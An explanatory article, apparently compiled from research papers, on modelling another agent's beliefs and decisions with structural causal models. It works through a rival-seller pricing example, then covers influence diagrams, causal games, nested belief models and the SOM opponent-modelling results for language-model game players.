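# Modelling another agent's decisions with structural causal models: hidden beliefs, structural functions and what behaviour can identify

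## What does it mean to model an agent with a structural causal model?

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically, using a function to compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what happens when someone changes part of a system, which correlations alone seldom reveal. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of what economists can learn from data, traces the diagrams behind these models to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who first used them to separate the causes of fur colour in guinea pigs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed SCMs into their present form in the 1990s.

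Most SCMs describe things like diseases, markets or machines. An SCM can also describe an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The variables are then the agent's observations, beliefs and actions, and the functions describe how observation leads to action. The difficulty is that an observer can often record what an agent saw and did, but not the belief that connects the two.

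### The parts of the model

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model (SCM) by four components. Exogenous variables, many of them plain noise, take their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables take theirs from inside it. Each endogenous variable has a structural function that computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. The fourth component is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

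Whether to treat a variable as exogenous (set outside the model) or endogenous (determined inside it) depends on the question. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) gives the example of interest rates. A central bank deciding on the rate should treat it as endogenous, but a company deciding whether to borrow can treat it as exogenous.

Now suppose that a shop wants to anticipate a rival seller. Each week the rival sees a signal of demand, S, which is 1 if the signal is strong and 0 if it is weak. It forms a belief B, which is 1 if it thinks demand is high. Then it sets a price A, which is 1 for a high price and 0 for a low one. The structural functions are:

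- S = U_S, where the noise term U_S is 1 in half of all weeks.
- B = S, unless U_B = 1, in which case B takes the opposite value. This error has probability 0.1.
- A = B, unless U_A = 1, in which case A takes the opposite value. This error has probability 0.2.

The three noise terms are independent of one another. B is endogenous because the model computes it, but it is also a latent variable because the shop cannot see it.

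The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, which here gives S → B → A. Because the graph has no cycles, the values of the noise terms determine the value of every other variable. By leaving out the arrow S → A, the shop assumes that the signal affects the price only through the belief.

From these functions, the shop can compute how likely a high price is after a strong signal. Either the seller reads the signal correctly and prices accordingly, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or it makes both errors and they cancel out, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. So P(A=1 given S=1) = 0.74. After a weak signal, the same method gives a 0.26 probability of a high price.

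### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside the model by replacing its structural function with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. Under do(B=1), the seller believes that demand is high whatever the signal, so only a pricing error can produce a low price. P(A=1 | do(B=1)) is therefore 0.8.

In this model, observing B=1 (if anyone could) would also give A=1 a probability of 0.8, because nothing outside the chain affects both belief and price. Observing and intervening give different results when we reason from price to belief. Observing a high price (A=1) raises the probability of a belief in high demand (B=1) from 0.5 to 0.8. If a regulator imposes the high price, that probability stays at 0.5, because prices do not cause beliefs in this graph.

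Conditional and interventional probabilities also differ when two variables share a hidden cause, and the difference can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients show. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The same problem would arise in the shop example if the owner's optimism both inflated the demand forecast and led them to favour high prices.

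A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different. For example, if the signal was strong one week but the seller charged a low price, we can ask whether the seller would have charged a high price had it believed that demand was high. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the standard procedure for answering such questions in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

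1. Abduction updates the noise in the light of the evidence. Two settings fit this week. Either the belief was right and the pricing went wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or the belief was wrong and the pricing followed it (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). Dividing each by their total of 0.26 gives probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31.
2. Action replaces the function for B with the constant 1.
3. Prediction recomputes the price with the noise held fixed. If the pricing went wrong, it goes wrong again and the price stays low. If only the belief was at fault, the price is now high.

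The answer is 0.31, far below the 0.8 from the plain intervention, because the low price is evidence of a pricing error. The same steps give 0.97 for a week with a weak signal and a low price.

### What the shop gains

As long as conditions stay the same, the shop can predict the price from the signal without B. A tally of past signals and prices would give 0.74 for a strong signal and 0.26 for a weak one. B becomes useful when something other than the signal changes the rival's belief. Suppose a trade magazine forecasts strong demand and the rival believes it regardless of its own signal, which amounts to do(B=1). In a week with a weak signal, the tally still gives 0.26, while the model gives 0.8.

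The model can also help explain the rival's behaviour. In the abduction step above, a slip in pricing is more than twice as likely as a mistaken belief in a week of strong demand signals and low prices. The shop may also be able to influence what its rival believes, for instance by publishing its own sales figures, and would then want to know what the rival would do if it believed something else.

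People do something similar without writing it down. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) notes that anyone reasoning about another mind forms an implicit model that predicts and explains actions from goals and beliefs, and that this model need only include the mental states relevant to the situation. The seller's model, for example, has no variable for goals or costs.

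*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to games between AI agents. The system represents an opponent as an SCM that runs from observations through latent variables, such as beliefs, to the opponent's next action. A language model proposes the intermediate variables and reasons along the graph to predict the next move.

### The seller's decisions and the seller's market

So far we have described a process model, the shop's SCM of how the seller turns observations into actions. The seller also has its own ideas about how price affects sales, which a second SCM, its world model, represents. An agent's world model is the SCM of the environment that we assume the agent relies on when it chooses.

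Let the low price be $5 and the high price $8. Suppose the seller thinks that in a week of high demand it would sell 100 units at the low price and 80 at the high one, and that in a week of low demand it would sell 60 and 30. Its world model has demand D and price A as direct causes of sales Q, with a noise term for everything else that affects sales, and revenue is price times Q. The seller compares do(A=0) with do(A=1) inside this model. If it believes demand is high, it expects $500 from the low price and $640 from the high one, so it chooses the high price. If it believes demand is low, it expects $300 and $240, so it chooses the low price. The process model summarises this calculation as one rule, that A follows B.

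Price is thus the last variable in the process model and a starting point in the world model. The shop computes do(B=1) in the process model to answer a question about the seller, whereas the seller computes do(A=1) in the world model to answer a question about its customers.

Neither model has to match the actual market. Suppose buyers are more sensitive to price than the seller thinks, and only 55 would pay $8 even in a week of high demand. The high price would then bring in $440, less than the $500 from the low price. An observer who knew the true market and assumed that the seller maximises revenue in it would predict the low price, and would be wrong four times out of five when the seller believed demand was high. To predict the choice, the observer needs to know the seller's beliefs about the market, including the mistaken ones.

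Several literatures make this distinction under different names. In economics, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) separates an objective game from each player's subjective model of it, which may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses one causal model for the true environment and another for an AI system's beliefs about it, and needs both to distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports whatever the system's own model makes most probable, even when that is false. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines a belief as any probabilistic statement derived from the agent's world model. On that definition, the seller's B is shorthand for a statement about D.

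The shop's process model can also be mistaken. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for this by separating what another agent actually knows from what the observer believes it knows. For example, the model takes the observer's own sophistication as given, but the observer has to estimate the rival's.

### What data can settle

The numbers 0.1 and 0.2 were stipulated. A real shop would have to learn them from data, and it should ask whether any amount of data would be enough before asking how much it needs. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Different models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observed behaviour. Lewbel defines identification using observational equivalence, so that a parameter is identified when no two different values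 of it are observationally equivalent. If the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible, the parameter is partially identified.

For the seller, records of signals and prices identify P(A=1 given S=1). They only partially identify the probability of a pricing error, because different pairs of error rates fit the same records. If each of the two kinds of error occurs less than half the time, the probability of a pricing error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26.

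Two causal models can fit the same observational data and still imply different experimental results. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two such models of a treatment and a recovery. In the first, one coin toss decides who gets the treatment and a separate toss decides who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, both tosses enter the functions for both treatment and recovery, but all four combinations of treatment and recovery are still equally common. The models therefore can't be distinguished by passive observation, however large the sample. If an experiment gave everyone the treatment, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

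Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that this is the normal situation. For almost any SCM, observations alone cannot answer some questions about interventions, and even complete experimental results cannot answer some counterfactual questions. The 0.31 computed earlier, for example, depends on the assumption that a pricing error reverses the price the seller would otherwise have charged, and no experiment that merely sets the belief and records the price could confirm that. Further assumptions about the graph or the functions can make some of these questions answerable. Even partial answers can be useful, as when Bellot and colleagues use them to bound an agent's future choices.

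### Tracking behaviour or describing a mind

On the "as if" reading, the model describes the seller's behaviour and B is a device for organising predictions, so using the model doesn't commit us to the seller really having a belief that sits between signal and price. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised this attitude as the intentional stance. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, a description that helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. They interpret their own SCMs in the same way, using them to represent an AI system's decisions without making claims about its actual architecture.

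An "as if" description claims little, so it is easy to find one that fits. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for a goal and a believed environment that would together make the system's behaviour optimal. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that there are generally many. So the fact that a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits the seller is no evidence that the seller has beliefs. The description can gain support by correctly predicting the seller's behaviour in circumstances that were not used to build it.

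On a stronger reading, B stands for something real. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that beliefs and preferences are real phenomena, as electrons are, even though nobody observes them directly. They call this view mentalism. They point out that a theory's content can go well beyond its evidence. For example, archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Mentalism in their sense makes no claims about brains, and they reject the idea that economists should explain choices by neural processes. Applied to the seller, mentalism would mean that some state of the seller carries the belief, and that changing this state while leaving the signal alone would produce a high price 80% of the time. It would also mean that evidence other than prices, such as internal forecasts or what the owner tells colleagues, could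 help establish whether B=1.

Claims about an agent's real beliefs need evidence about the agent itself, which is easy to confuse with evidence about the observer's model. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers beliefs as latent variables from behaviour and finds that altering these variables changes the predicted actions in systematic ways. This shows that the predictor uses its belief variables, but not that the agents it predicts have matching states.

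*General agents contain world models* (2025) derives a model of the environment from an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It argues that more capable agents must have learned more accurate models. This claim is much stronger than saying that an agent behaves as if it had a model, because it requires the policy to contain the information in that model. It isn't a claim about mechanism, though, since a policy can contain this information without a separate component that stores it.

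Experimenters can also act on the agent directly. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 made better choices in a game when the experimenters gave it a correct belief about its opponent at the moment of decision. This resembles the trade magazine's forecast in the seller example, because the belief arrives as text through the agent's inputs. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether it then replaces a belief the model had already formed.

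## How are an agent's observations, beliefs, goals and choices written as variables and functions?

The seller's process model contains the rule for setting a price according to belief, and the seller's world model contains the reasons for adopting that rule. Modellers show the choice and the reasons for it in one graph by marking which variables the agent chooses and which it cares about.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

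An influence diagram describes one agent's decision problem with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are variables that the agent doesn't control, decision nodes are its choices, and utility nodes measure what it gains. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

For the seller, demand D and the signal S are chance nodes, price A is a decision node and revenue R is a utility node. The arrows are D → S, S → A, D → R and A → R. There is no arrow from D to A because the seller can't see demand. Suppose the seller thinks demand is high in half of all weeks and that the signal is right 90% of the time. After a strong signal, it expects 0.9 × $640 + 0.1 × $240 = $600 from the high price and $480 from the low one. After a weak signal, it expects $280 from the high price and $320 from the low one. Its best decision rule is to charge the high price after a strong signal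 and the low price after a weak one.

Once the observer has solved the diagram, Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, replace each decision node with an ordinary node that follows the best rule. The observer can then infer what an agent knows from what it does. In their example, Iraq may have tested whether an American anthrax vaccine works, and would buy anthrax only if it had found that the vaccine fails. American satellites then see a fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant. The fire suggests that Iraq is building a missile to carry anthrax, which would make sense only if the vaccine were ineffective, so the United States gains evidence that its own vaccine fails.

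Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extend influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. One agent's best decision rule may depend on another's, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. They call decision A strategically relevant to decision B if the agent making B needs to consider the rule for A. They can read this relevance from the graph and use it to split a large game into smaller ones, which they solve in sequence.

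In these diagrams, the arrows between chance nodes may represent only correlation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal model whatever decision rules the agents adopt, meaning that it then gives the right probabilities under every intervention. A structural causal game also has noise terms and deterministic functions, so it becomes an SCM once the decision rules are filled in as the agents' structural functions.

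Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, arranges these models by the number of agents and the kind of question they can answer:

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Interventions | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Counterfactuals | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

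Some researchers use ordinary SCMs without utilities. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, label some of an SCM's variables as belonging to agents and treat a decision as an intervention on one of them. In their example, a distracted driver fails to brake for an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes instead. The structural functions describe this default behaviour, and intervening to stop the assistant from braking produces a collision. This approach is useful for working out who could have prevented an outcome. It doesn't model why the assistant brakes, so it can't be used to predict what the assistant would do if its incentives changed.

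### Writing a decision rule as a function

A decision rule gives probabilities, so to write it as a deterministic structural function, the modeller moves all the randomness into a noise term. Hammond and colleagues point out that there are usually infinitely many ways to do this, and that the modeller's choice among them can change the answers to counterfactual questions.

Take the seller's rule, which gives the high price a probability of 0.8 if it believes demand is high and 0.2 if it believes demand is low. Here are three ways to write it:

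- **Reversal.** The seller intends to follow its belief, but in 20% of weeks a slip reverses the price. This is the function used so far.
- **Shared cut-off.** Each week the seller has a level of caution, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It charges the high price if its caution is below 0.8 when it believes demand is high, or below 0.2 when it believes demand is low.
- **Separate draws.** The seller makes one random draw for use if it believes demand is high and an independent one for use if it believes demand is low.

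All three give the same probabilities for every observation and for every intervention on the belief. They differ on whether a seller that believed demand was high but charged the low price would have charged the high price if it had believed demand was low. Under reversal the probability is 1, because the same slip would have turned a low price into a high one. Under the shared cut-off it is 0, because a seller too cautious to charge the high price when it believes demand is high would also be too cautious when it believes demand is low. With separate draws it is 0.2.

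| What happened | Question | Reversal | Shared cut-off | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed high, charged low | High price if it had believed low? | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Believed low, charged low | High price if it had believed high? | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Strong signal, charged low | High price if it had believed high? | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The 0.31 in the last row is the answer given earlier, which assumed reversal.

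Hammond and colleagues recommend separate draws when nothing is known about how the agent randomises. They also give the agent an independent draw for each decision rule it might adopt. This matches the usual assumption in game theory that players randomise independently in each situation, but that assumption is a convention, not a finding about real agents. For a shopkeeper whose caution lasts all week, the shared cut-off seems more plausible.

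### Mechanism variables

Suppose the government introduces a tax of $3 on each unit sold. The seller now keeps $2 per unit at the low price and $5 at the high one. In a week of high demand it expects $200 from the low price and $400 from the high price, and in a week of low demand it expects $120 and $150. The high price is better either way, so the seller's choice should no longer depend on its belief about demand. If it still chooses the wrong price in 20% of weeks, the probability of a high price when it believes demand is low rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A process model with a fixed rule for A would still predict 0.2.

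To capture this, Hammond and colleagues give every variable in the game a mechanism variable, whose value is the whole rule or probability distribution that governs the original variable. The mechanism variable for the price, Π_A, is the seller's decision rule, and the one for revenue, Θ_R, describes how revenue depends on demand and price. An arrow from Θ_R to Π_A means that the seller takes this relationship into account when choosing its rule. The tax is an intervention on Θ_R that affects the price through Π_A. Researchers can also look for this kind of response to find out which parts of a system are agents.

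The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their decision rules. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm that sees only whether the worker went to university. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

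Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates. Graduates get 3.5 on average and everyone else gets nothing, so the average worker gets 1.75. If the firm does know, it realises that a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everybody, and the average worker gets 4.25. In the graph, the unannounced lottery changes the worker's decision but not the firm's rule, whereas the announced lottery changes the worker's decision rule, and the firm's rule changes in response.

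To compute such responses, the modeller must specify how agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues do this with rationality relations, which list the rules an agent might adopt given the other mechanisms. An agent might pick a best response, settle for a good enough one or choose at random. Because a relation can allow several rules, a causal question may have several answers. If an outsider forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. When two agents respond to each other, the arrows between their decision rules form a cycle, although the graph of the ordinary variables has none.

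### Adding beliefs and goals

An influence diagram has no node for the seller's belief. The 0.9 probability of high demand after a strong signal follows from the rest of the diagram. Milch and Koller make beliefs explicit by adding a true-or-false node for each statement of the form "this agent gives X a probability of at least r". Their algorithm finds which of the agent's observations are relevant to X, computes the probability of X for each combination of them, and sets the node to true when that probability is at least r.

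For instance, one belief node represents whether Iraq thinks an attack is at least 80% likely to cause medium or high American casualties. Iraq has observed five variables by this stage, but only two matter, because the node is true only if the vaccine is ineffective and the missile exists. An observer with no further evidence assigns a probability of 0.16 that the node is true, which rises to 0.8 if the observer learns that the vaccine is ineffective.

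These nodes describe beliefs, but intervening on them would not change the agent's behaviour. Arrows run from the observations to both the belief and the decision, but none runs from the belief to the decision. Such nodes are enough for inferring what Iraq believes, but not for predicting what the seller in the shop example would do under do(B=1). That prediction requires the belief to lie on the path between signal and price.

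Milch and Koller represent uncertainty about an agent's observations and goals by adding variables. If the United States doesn't know whether Iraq saw the vaccine results, one variable represents whether Iraq saw them and another represents what it saw, with "unknown" as a possible value. Preference variables alter the agent's utility. One describes how averse Iraq is to dealing with criminal weapons sellers, which Iraq knows and the United States does not.

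The belief-desire-intention model, which draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, makes both beliefs and goals causes of action. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, write it as an SCM for simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as shops or cafés, in six categories. The graph is π → d → g ← b, with a further arrow g → τ, and it has three structural functions:

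- d = h_d(π, ε_d): the pedestrian's stable preferences π and some noise determine which category it wants today.
- g = h_g(d, b, ε_g): the desired category d and the beliefs b about which places are open determine the goal, again with some noise.
- τ = h_τ(g, ε_τ): the pedestrian takes a route τ that is close to the shortest path to the goal.

The function h_g removes every place that the pedestrian believes is closed and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, a pedestrian who wants coffee might normally choose among four cafés with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If they believe the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Every place in the simulation is open, so any belief in b that a place is closed is false.

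In this graph, preferences and beliefs both affect the goal, but neither affects the other. A belief can change which café the pedestrian walks to, but it can't make them want something other than coffee. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing mental states, allows beliefs to affect desires directly. For example, believing that a shop is open may prompt a desire to buy groceries. The SCM would need an arrow from b to d to represent this, and intervening on a belief could then change what the agent wants as well as where it goes. Doering and colleagues' graph is easier to work with, but it suits agents whose tastes don't depend on what they think is available.

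### Models that contain other models

Players in a game have beliefs about one another, including about what the others believe. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, represent these beliefs with a network of blocks. Each block is a multi-agent influence diagram that describes one way of seeing the game. Special nodes inside a block give the probability that a player assigns to another player using each block to make a decision. In one of their examples, a baseball manager, Bob, is sure that a runner is slow but thinks there is an 80% chance that the opposing manager, Alice, believes the runner is fast. The runner is slow in one block and fast in another, and Bob's node assigns a probability of 0.8 to Alice using the second block.

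A player may also depart from its own best plan. Gal and Pfeffer therefore distinguish a player's best response, which is what it should do given its beliefs, from the strategy it actually plays. The seller's best response is to follow its belief, but under the strategy it actually plays, it does so 80% of the time.

Now suppose that the shop is deciding whether to run a discount next week. The seller sets its price at the same time, so it has to guess what the shop will do. Let E be 1 if the seller expects a discount. It charges the low price if E = 1 and the high price if E = 0, with the usual 20% chance of a slip. The shop's earnings are:

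| | Seller charges low price | Seller charges high price |
|---|---|---|
| Shop runs discount | $350 | $450 |
| Shop runs no discount | $200 | $500 |

The shop ran a discount in the same week last year, so it thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller expects another. The probability of a low price is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The shop expects $388 with a discount and $314 without, so it runs one. If it were sure that the seller expected no discount, the probability of a low price would be 0.2, and the shop would expect $430 with a discount and $440 without. It would then not run one, so its best choice depends on what it thinks the seller expects it to do.

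This takes three blocks. One contains the shop's actual decision, and the other two contain the seller's possible views of the shop, that it always discounts or that it never does. The process model has an arrow to the seller's price from E but not from the shop's discount, because the seller can't see the discount in advance. If the shop secretly decides on a discount, the seller's price therefore stays the same, but if the shop announces the discount, E changes.

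The seller may also realise that the shop is working this out, in which case the seller's view of the shop has to include the shop's guess about E. More reasoning of this kind need not lead to a single answer. The shop's best move is to run a discount if it is sure that the seller expects one, and not to if it is sure that the seller expects none, so either expectation would prove correct.

Each level also makes the model larger. Gal and Pfeffer show how to convert a network of blocks into a single multi-agent influence diagram, whose size is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. A block for the shop and the seller has eight nodes if it includes two decisions, two payoffs and a node for each player's view of each decision, so with two agents it adds at most 16 variables to the diagram. Each level adds one block if every block refers to just one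 model of the other player, but the number of new blocks doubles with each level if every block refers to two, as the shop's does.

| Levels of nesting | Maximum variables, one model of the other player | Maximum variables, two models of the other player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | 112 |
| 3 | 64 | 240 |

Reusing blocks slows this growth. Gal and Pfeffer can represent an endless chain of "I think that you think that I think" with two blocks that refer to each other.

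Milch and Koller's method needs even fewer nodes, only one for each statement. In their example, they ask whether Iraq thinks it at least 30% likely that, if Iraq starts work on the missile, the United States will be at least 90% sure that Iraq has anthrax. This takes four extra nodes: one for having the anthrax, one for starting the missile, one for the American belief and one for the Iraqi belief about it. The time to fill in a belief node can still grow exponentially with the number of relevant observations. The method also assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have seen different things. Without that assumption, Milch and Koller note, the modeller has to decide whether to represent each agent's uncertainty about the others' probabilities, and at what level to stop.

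### Assumptions behind the variables

The choice of variables is an assumption. Doering and colleagues fix the categories and places in advance, so their model can't represent a pedestrian who is out for a walk with no destination. They also train their system on the simulated pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, and don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal them. The seller's original process model had no variable for costs or taxes, so it couldn't predict the response to the $3 tax.

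A modeller also has to decide whether a belief is a single value or a probability distribution. The seller's B is 1 if it thinks demand is high, but given its revenue figures, it should charge the high price whenever it gives high demand a probability above 0.3. At 0.4, it thinks demand is probably low, yet expects $400 from the high price and $380 from the low one. If B = 1 means that the seller thinks high demand is more likely than not, B is 0 this week, and the rule that price follows belief wrongly predicts the low price.

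The same problem arises with beliefs about other people. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* represents an agent's belief about its opponent's sophistication as one number between 0 and 1. The agent starts from its own sophistication and adjusts the number as it observes the opponent's behaviour. A value of 0.5 could describe an agent that is confident its opponent is average, or one that can't tell whether its opponent is a novice or an expert. These two agents might sensibly act differently. For instance, the uncertain one might test the opponent before committing itself.

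Hammond et al. and Doering et al. both assume that the noise terms are independent. If they are not, a model can make wrong predictions even when each of its error rates is correct. Suppose the seller still misreads the signal in 10% of weeks and slips in its pricing in 20%, but every misreading happens in a week when it also slips, perhaps because the same tired employee does both jobs. The two errors cancel out in those weeks, so the probability of a high price after a strong signal is 0.9, instead of the 0.74 that independent errors would give. A shop that knew the rate of misreading and assumed independent errors would conclude from the 0.9 that the seller never slips in its pricing. It would then expect do(B=1) to produce a high price every time, when the true probability is 0.8.

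## How well do such models work when built from observed behaviour?

So far, the modeller has chosen the seller's variables, arrows and error rates by hand. A program that faces a real opponent needs another way to get them. Researchers have recently tried letting a language model propose them during play, training a neural network on simulated agents whose beliefs are recorded, and working backwards from people's choices on the assumption that they choose sensibly.

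Structural causal models built from observed behaviour often predict an agent's actions better than simpler methods do. It is harder to tell whether the beliefs in their graphs correspond to anything in the agent, because quite different graphs can predict the same actions.

### Building a graph during play

Cao and colleagues designed SOM, short for Structured Opponent Modeling, for language models that play games against one another. SOM starts with an arrow from every observation to the opponent's action and no variables in between. For the seller, this would mean S → A, plus an arrow to A from anything else the shop can see, such as last week's price. After each of the opponent's moves, SOM revises the graph in four steps:

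1. **Reflection.** The language model reads the history and the latest move, then writes an explanation of how the opponent might have got from what it saw to what it did.
2. **Extraction.** A second prompt turns the explanation into a causal chain, such as "last round's average → estimate of this round's average → action". A chain has at most one intermediate variable.
3. **Merging.** The language model checks whether the new intermediate variable means the same as one already in the graph. If it does, SOM adds 1 to the existing variable's count. If not, the new variable enters the graph with a count of 1.
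4. **Pruning.** SOM keeps the two intermediate variables with the highest counts and deletes the rest.

To predict the next move, SOM works through the graph from the observations to the action. The language model serves as the structural functions, inferring each variable's value from the values of its direct causes and some similar examples from earlier rounds. It gives each variable a single value, so after a strong signal SOM could predict that the seller will charge the high price, but it wouldn't give the probability of 0.74.

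SOM takes its examples from its own correct predictions of moves, storing every step of the reasoning behind each one. It uses the same graph for all opponents but keeps a separate store of examples for each, which is how it adapts to individuals.

The finished graphs look reasonable. In a number-guessing game, SOM's graph had two intermediate variables: the opponent's estimate of the current average, which depends on the last round's average, and the opponent's strategy for adjusting its choice, which depends on its past choices. In an auction for water, the intermediate variables were the opponent's urgency and aggressiveness, which depend on its health and money.

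### SOM's results

In the guessing game, five players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins the round. Tied players all win, unless all five choose the same number. Cao and colleagues estimate that equally good players would each win 20–30% of rounds.

In the auction, five players each start with 8 health points and receive $100 a day to bid for a single supply of water. The highest bidder gains 2 points. Everyone else loses as many points as the number of days in a row they have gone without water, and a player with no points left is out. A game lasts up to ten days.

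OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, released in 2024, played with SOM and with several other methods. Chain of thought makes the model write out its reasoning, and tree of thoughts makes it explore several lines of reasoning. K-level reasoning makes it consider what the other players expect one another to do. Reflexion makes it write notes on its past results. Every method had five practice episodes, and SOM's graph stayed fixed after that. These are the averages over seven types of opponent:

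| Method | Guessing game: share of rounds won | Auction: days survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.08 | 5.1 |
| Tree of thoughts | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| Reflexion | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| Chain of thought | 0.35 | 5.8 |
| K-level reasoning | 0.45 | 7.1 |
| SOM | 0.53 | 7.8 |

SOM's lead varies with the opponent. In the guessing game, SOM won 64% of rounds against opponents that used a mixture of methods, and Reflexion, the next best, won 54%. Against opponents using Reflexion, SOM won 47%, give or take 8 points, and K-level reasoning won 45%. Against GPT-4o alone, K-level reasoning won 84% and SOM won 80%.

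SOM did worse in the auction than the simpler K-level reasoning when all four opponents used SOM. Against those opponents, a player using SOM survived 4.9 days, while a player using K-level reasoning survived 6.1.

Cao and colleagues also tested a game of deduction. Three of the four players have the same secret word and the fourth has a similar one. The players describe their words and vote on who is the odd one out. SOM won more often than the other methods in either role.

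SOM also uses more computation than the other methods. In the guessing game, K-level reasoning used about 25,000 tokens per game (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). SOM used about 97,000 while building its graph and 36,000 once the graph was fixed. Some of its advantage might disappear if the other methods could do as much reasoning.

### Which parts of SOM help

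Cao and colleagues added the parts one at a time in the guessing game to see what each contributes. Their measure of prediction error was the average gap between the predicted and actual choices, as a percentage of the actual choice.

| Version | Prediction error | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate variables as well | 27.1% | 0.51 |
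| With pruning as well | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With stored examples as well (full SOM) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The first graph, which contains no beliefs, removes 12.6 of the 17.7 percentage points of prediction error that the full system removes. Adding intermediate variables removes only another 3.3 points, but it raises the share of rounds won from 0.19 to 0.51.

One possible reason is that winning depends on predicting the average, while the error is measured for each opponent separately. Suppose the four opponents choose 16, 20, 20 and 24. A player who overestimates every choice by 25% would choose 19 and lose to the opponent who chose 16. A player who overestimates the 16 and one of the 20s by 25%, and underestimates the other two by 25%, would choose 15 and win, because the mistakes nearly cancel out. Both players have a prediction error of 25%. Intermediate variables may help by making SOM's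 mistakes less one-sided, which would not show in the error measure.

The later additions have smaller effects. A test run has 50 rounds, and pruning adds one or two wins per run.

Cao and colleagues then gave a finished graph and its stored examples to two weaker language models, without further training. These models faced GPT-4o with chain of thought, the type of opponent that SOM had built the graph for.

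| Player | Prediction error | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B with chain of thought | 76.1% | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-3-8B with SOM's model | 45.8% | 0.31 |
| Mixtral-8B with chain of thought | 95.6% | 0.02 |
| Mixtral-8B with SOM's model | 65.2% | 0.27 |

So SOM's model of an opponent contains information that other players can use. The test doesn't show how much of that information is in the graph, because the examples contain GPT-4o's successful reasoning about the same type of opponent. A further test could give the weaker models the examples without the graph, or with its arrows rearranged.

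### Why SOM's graph could still be wrong

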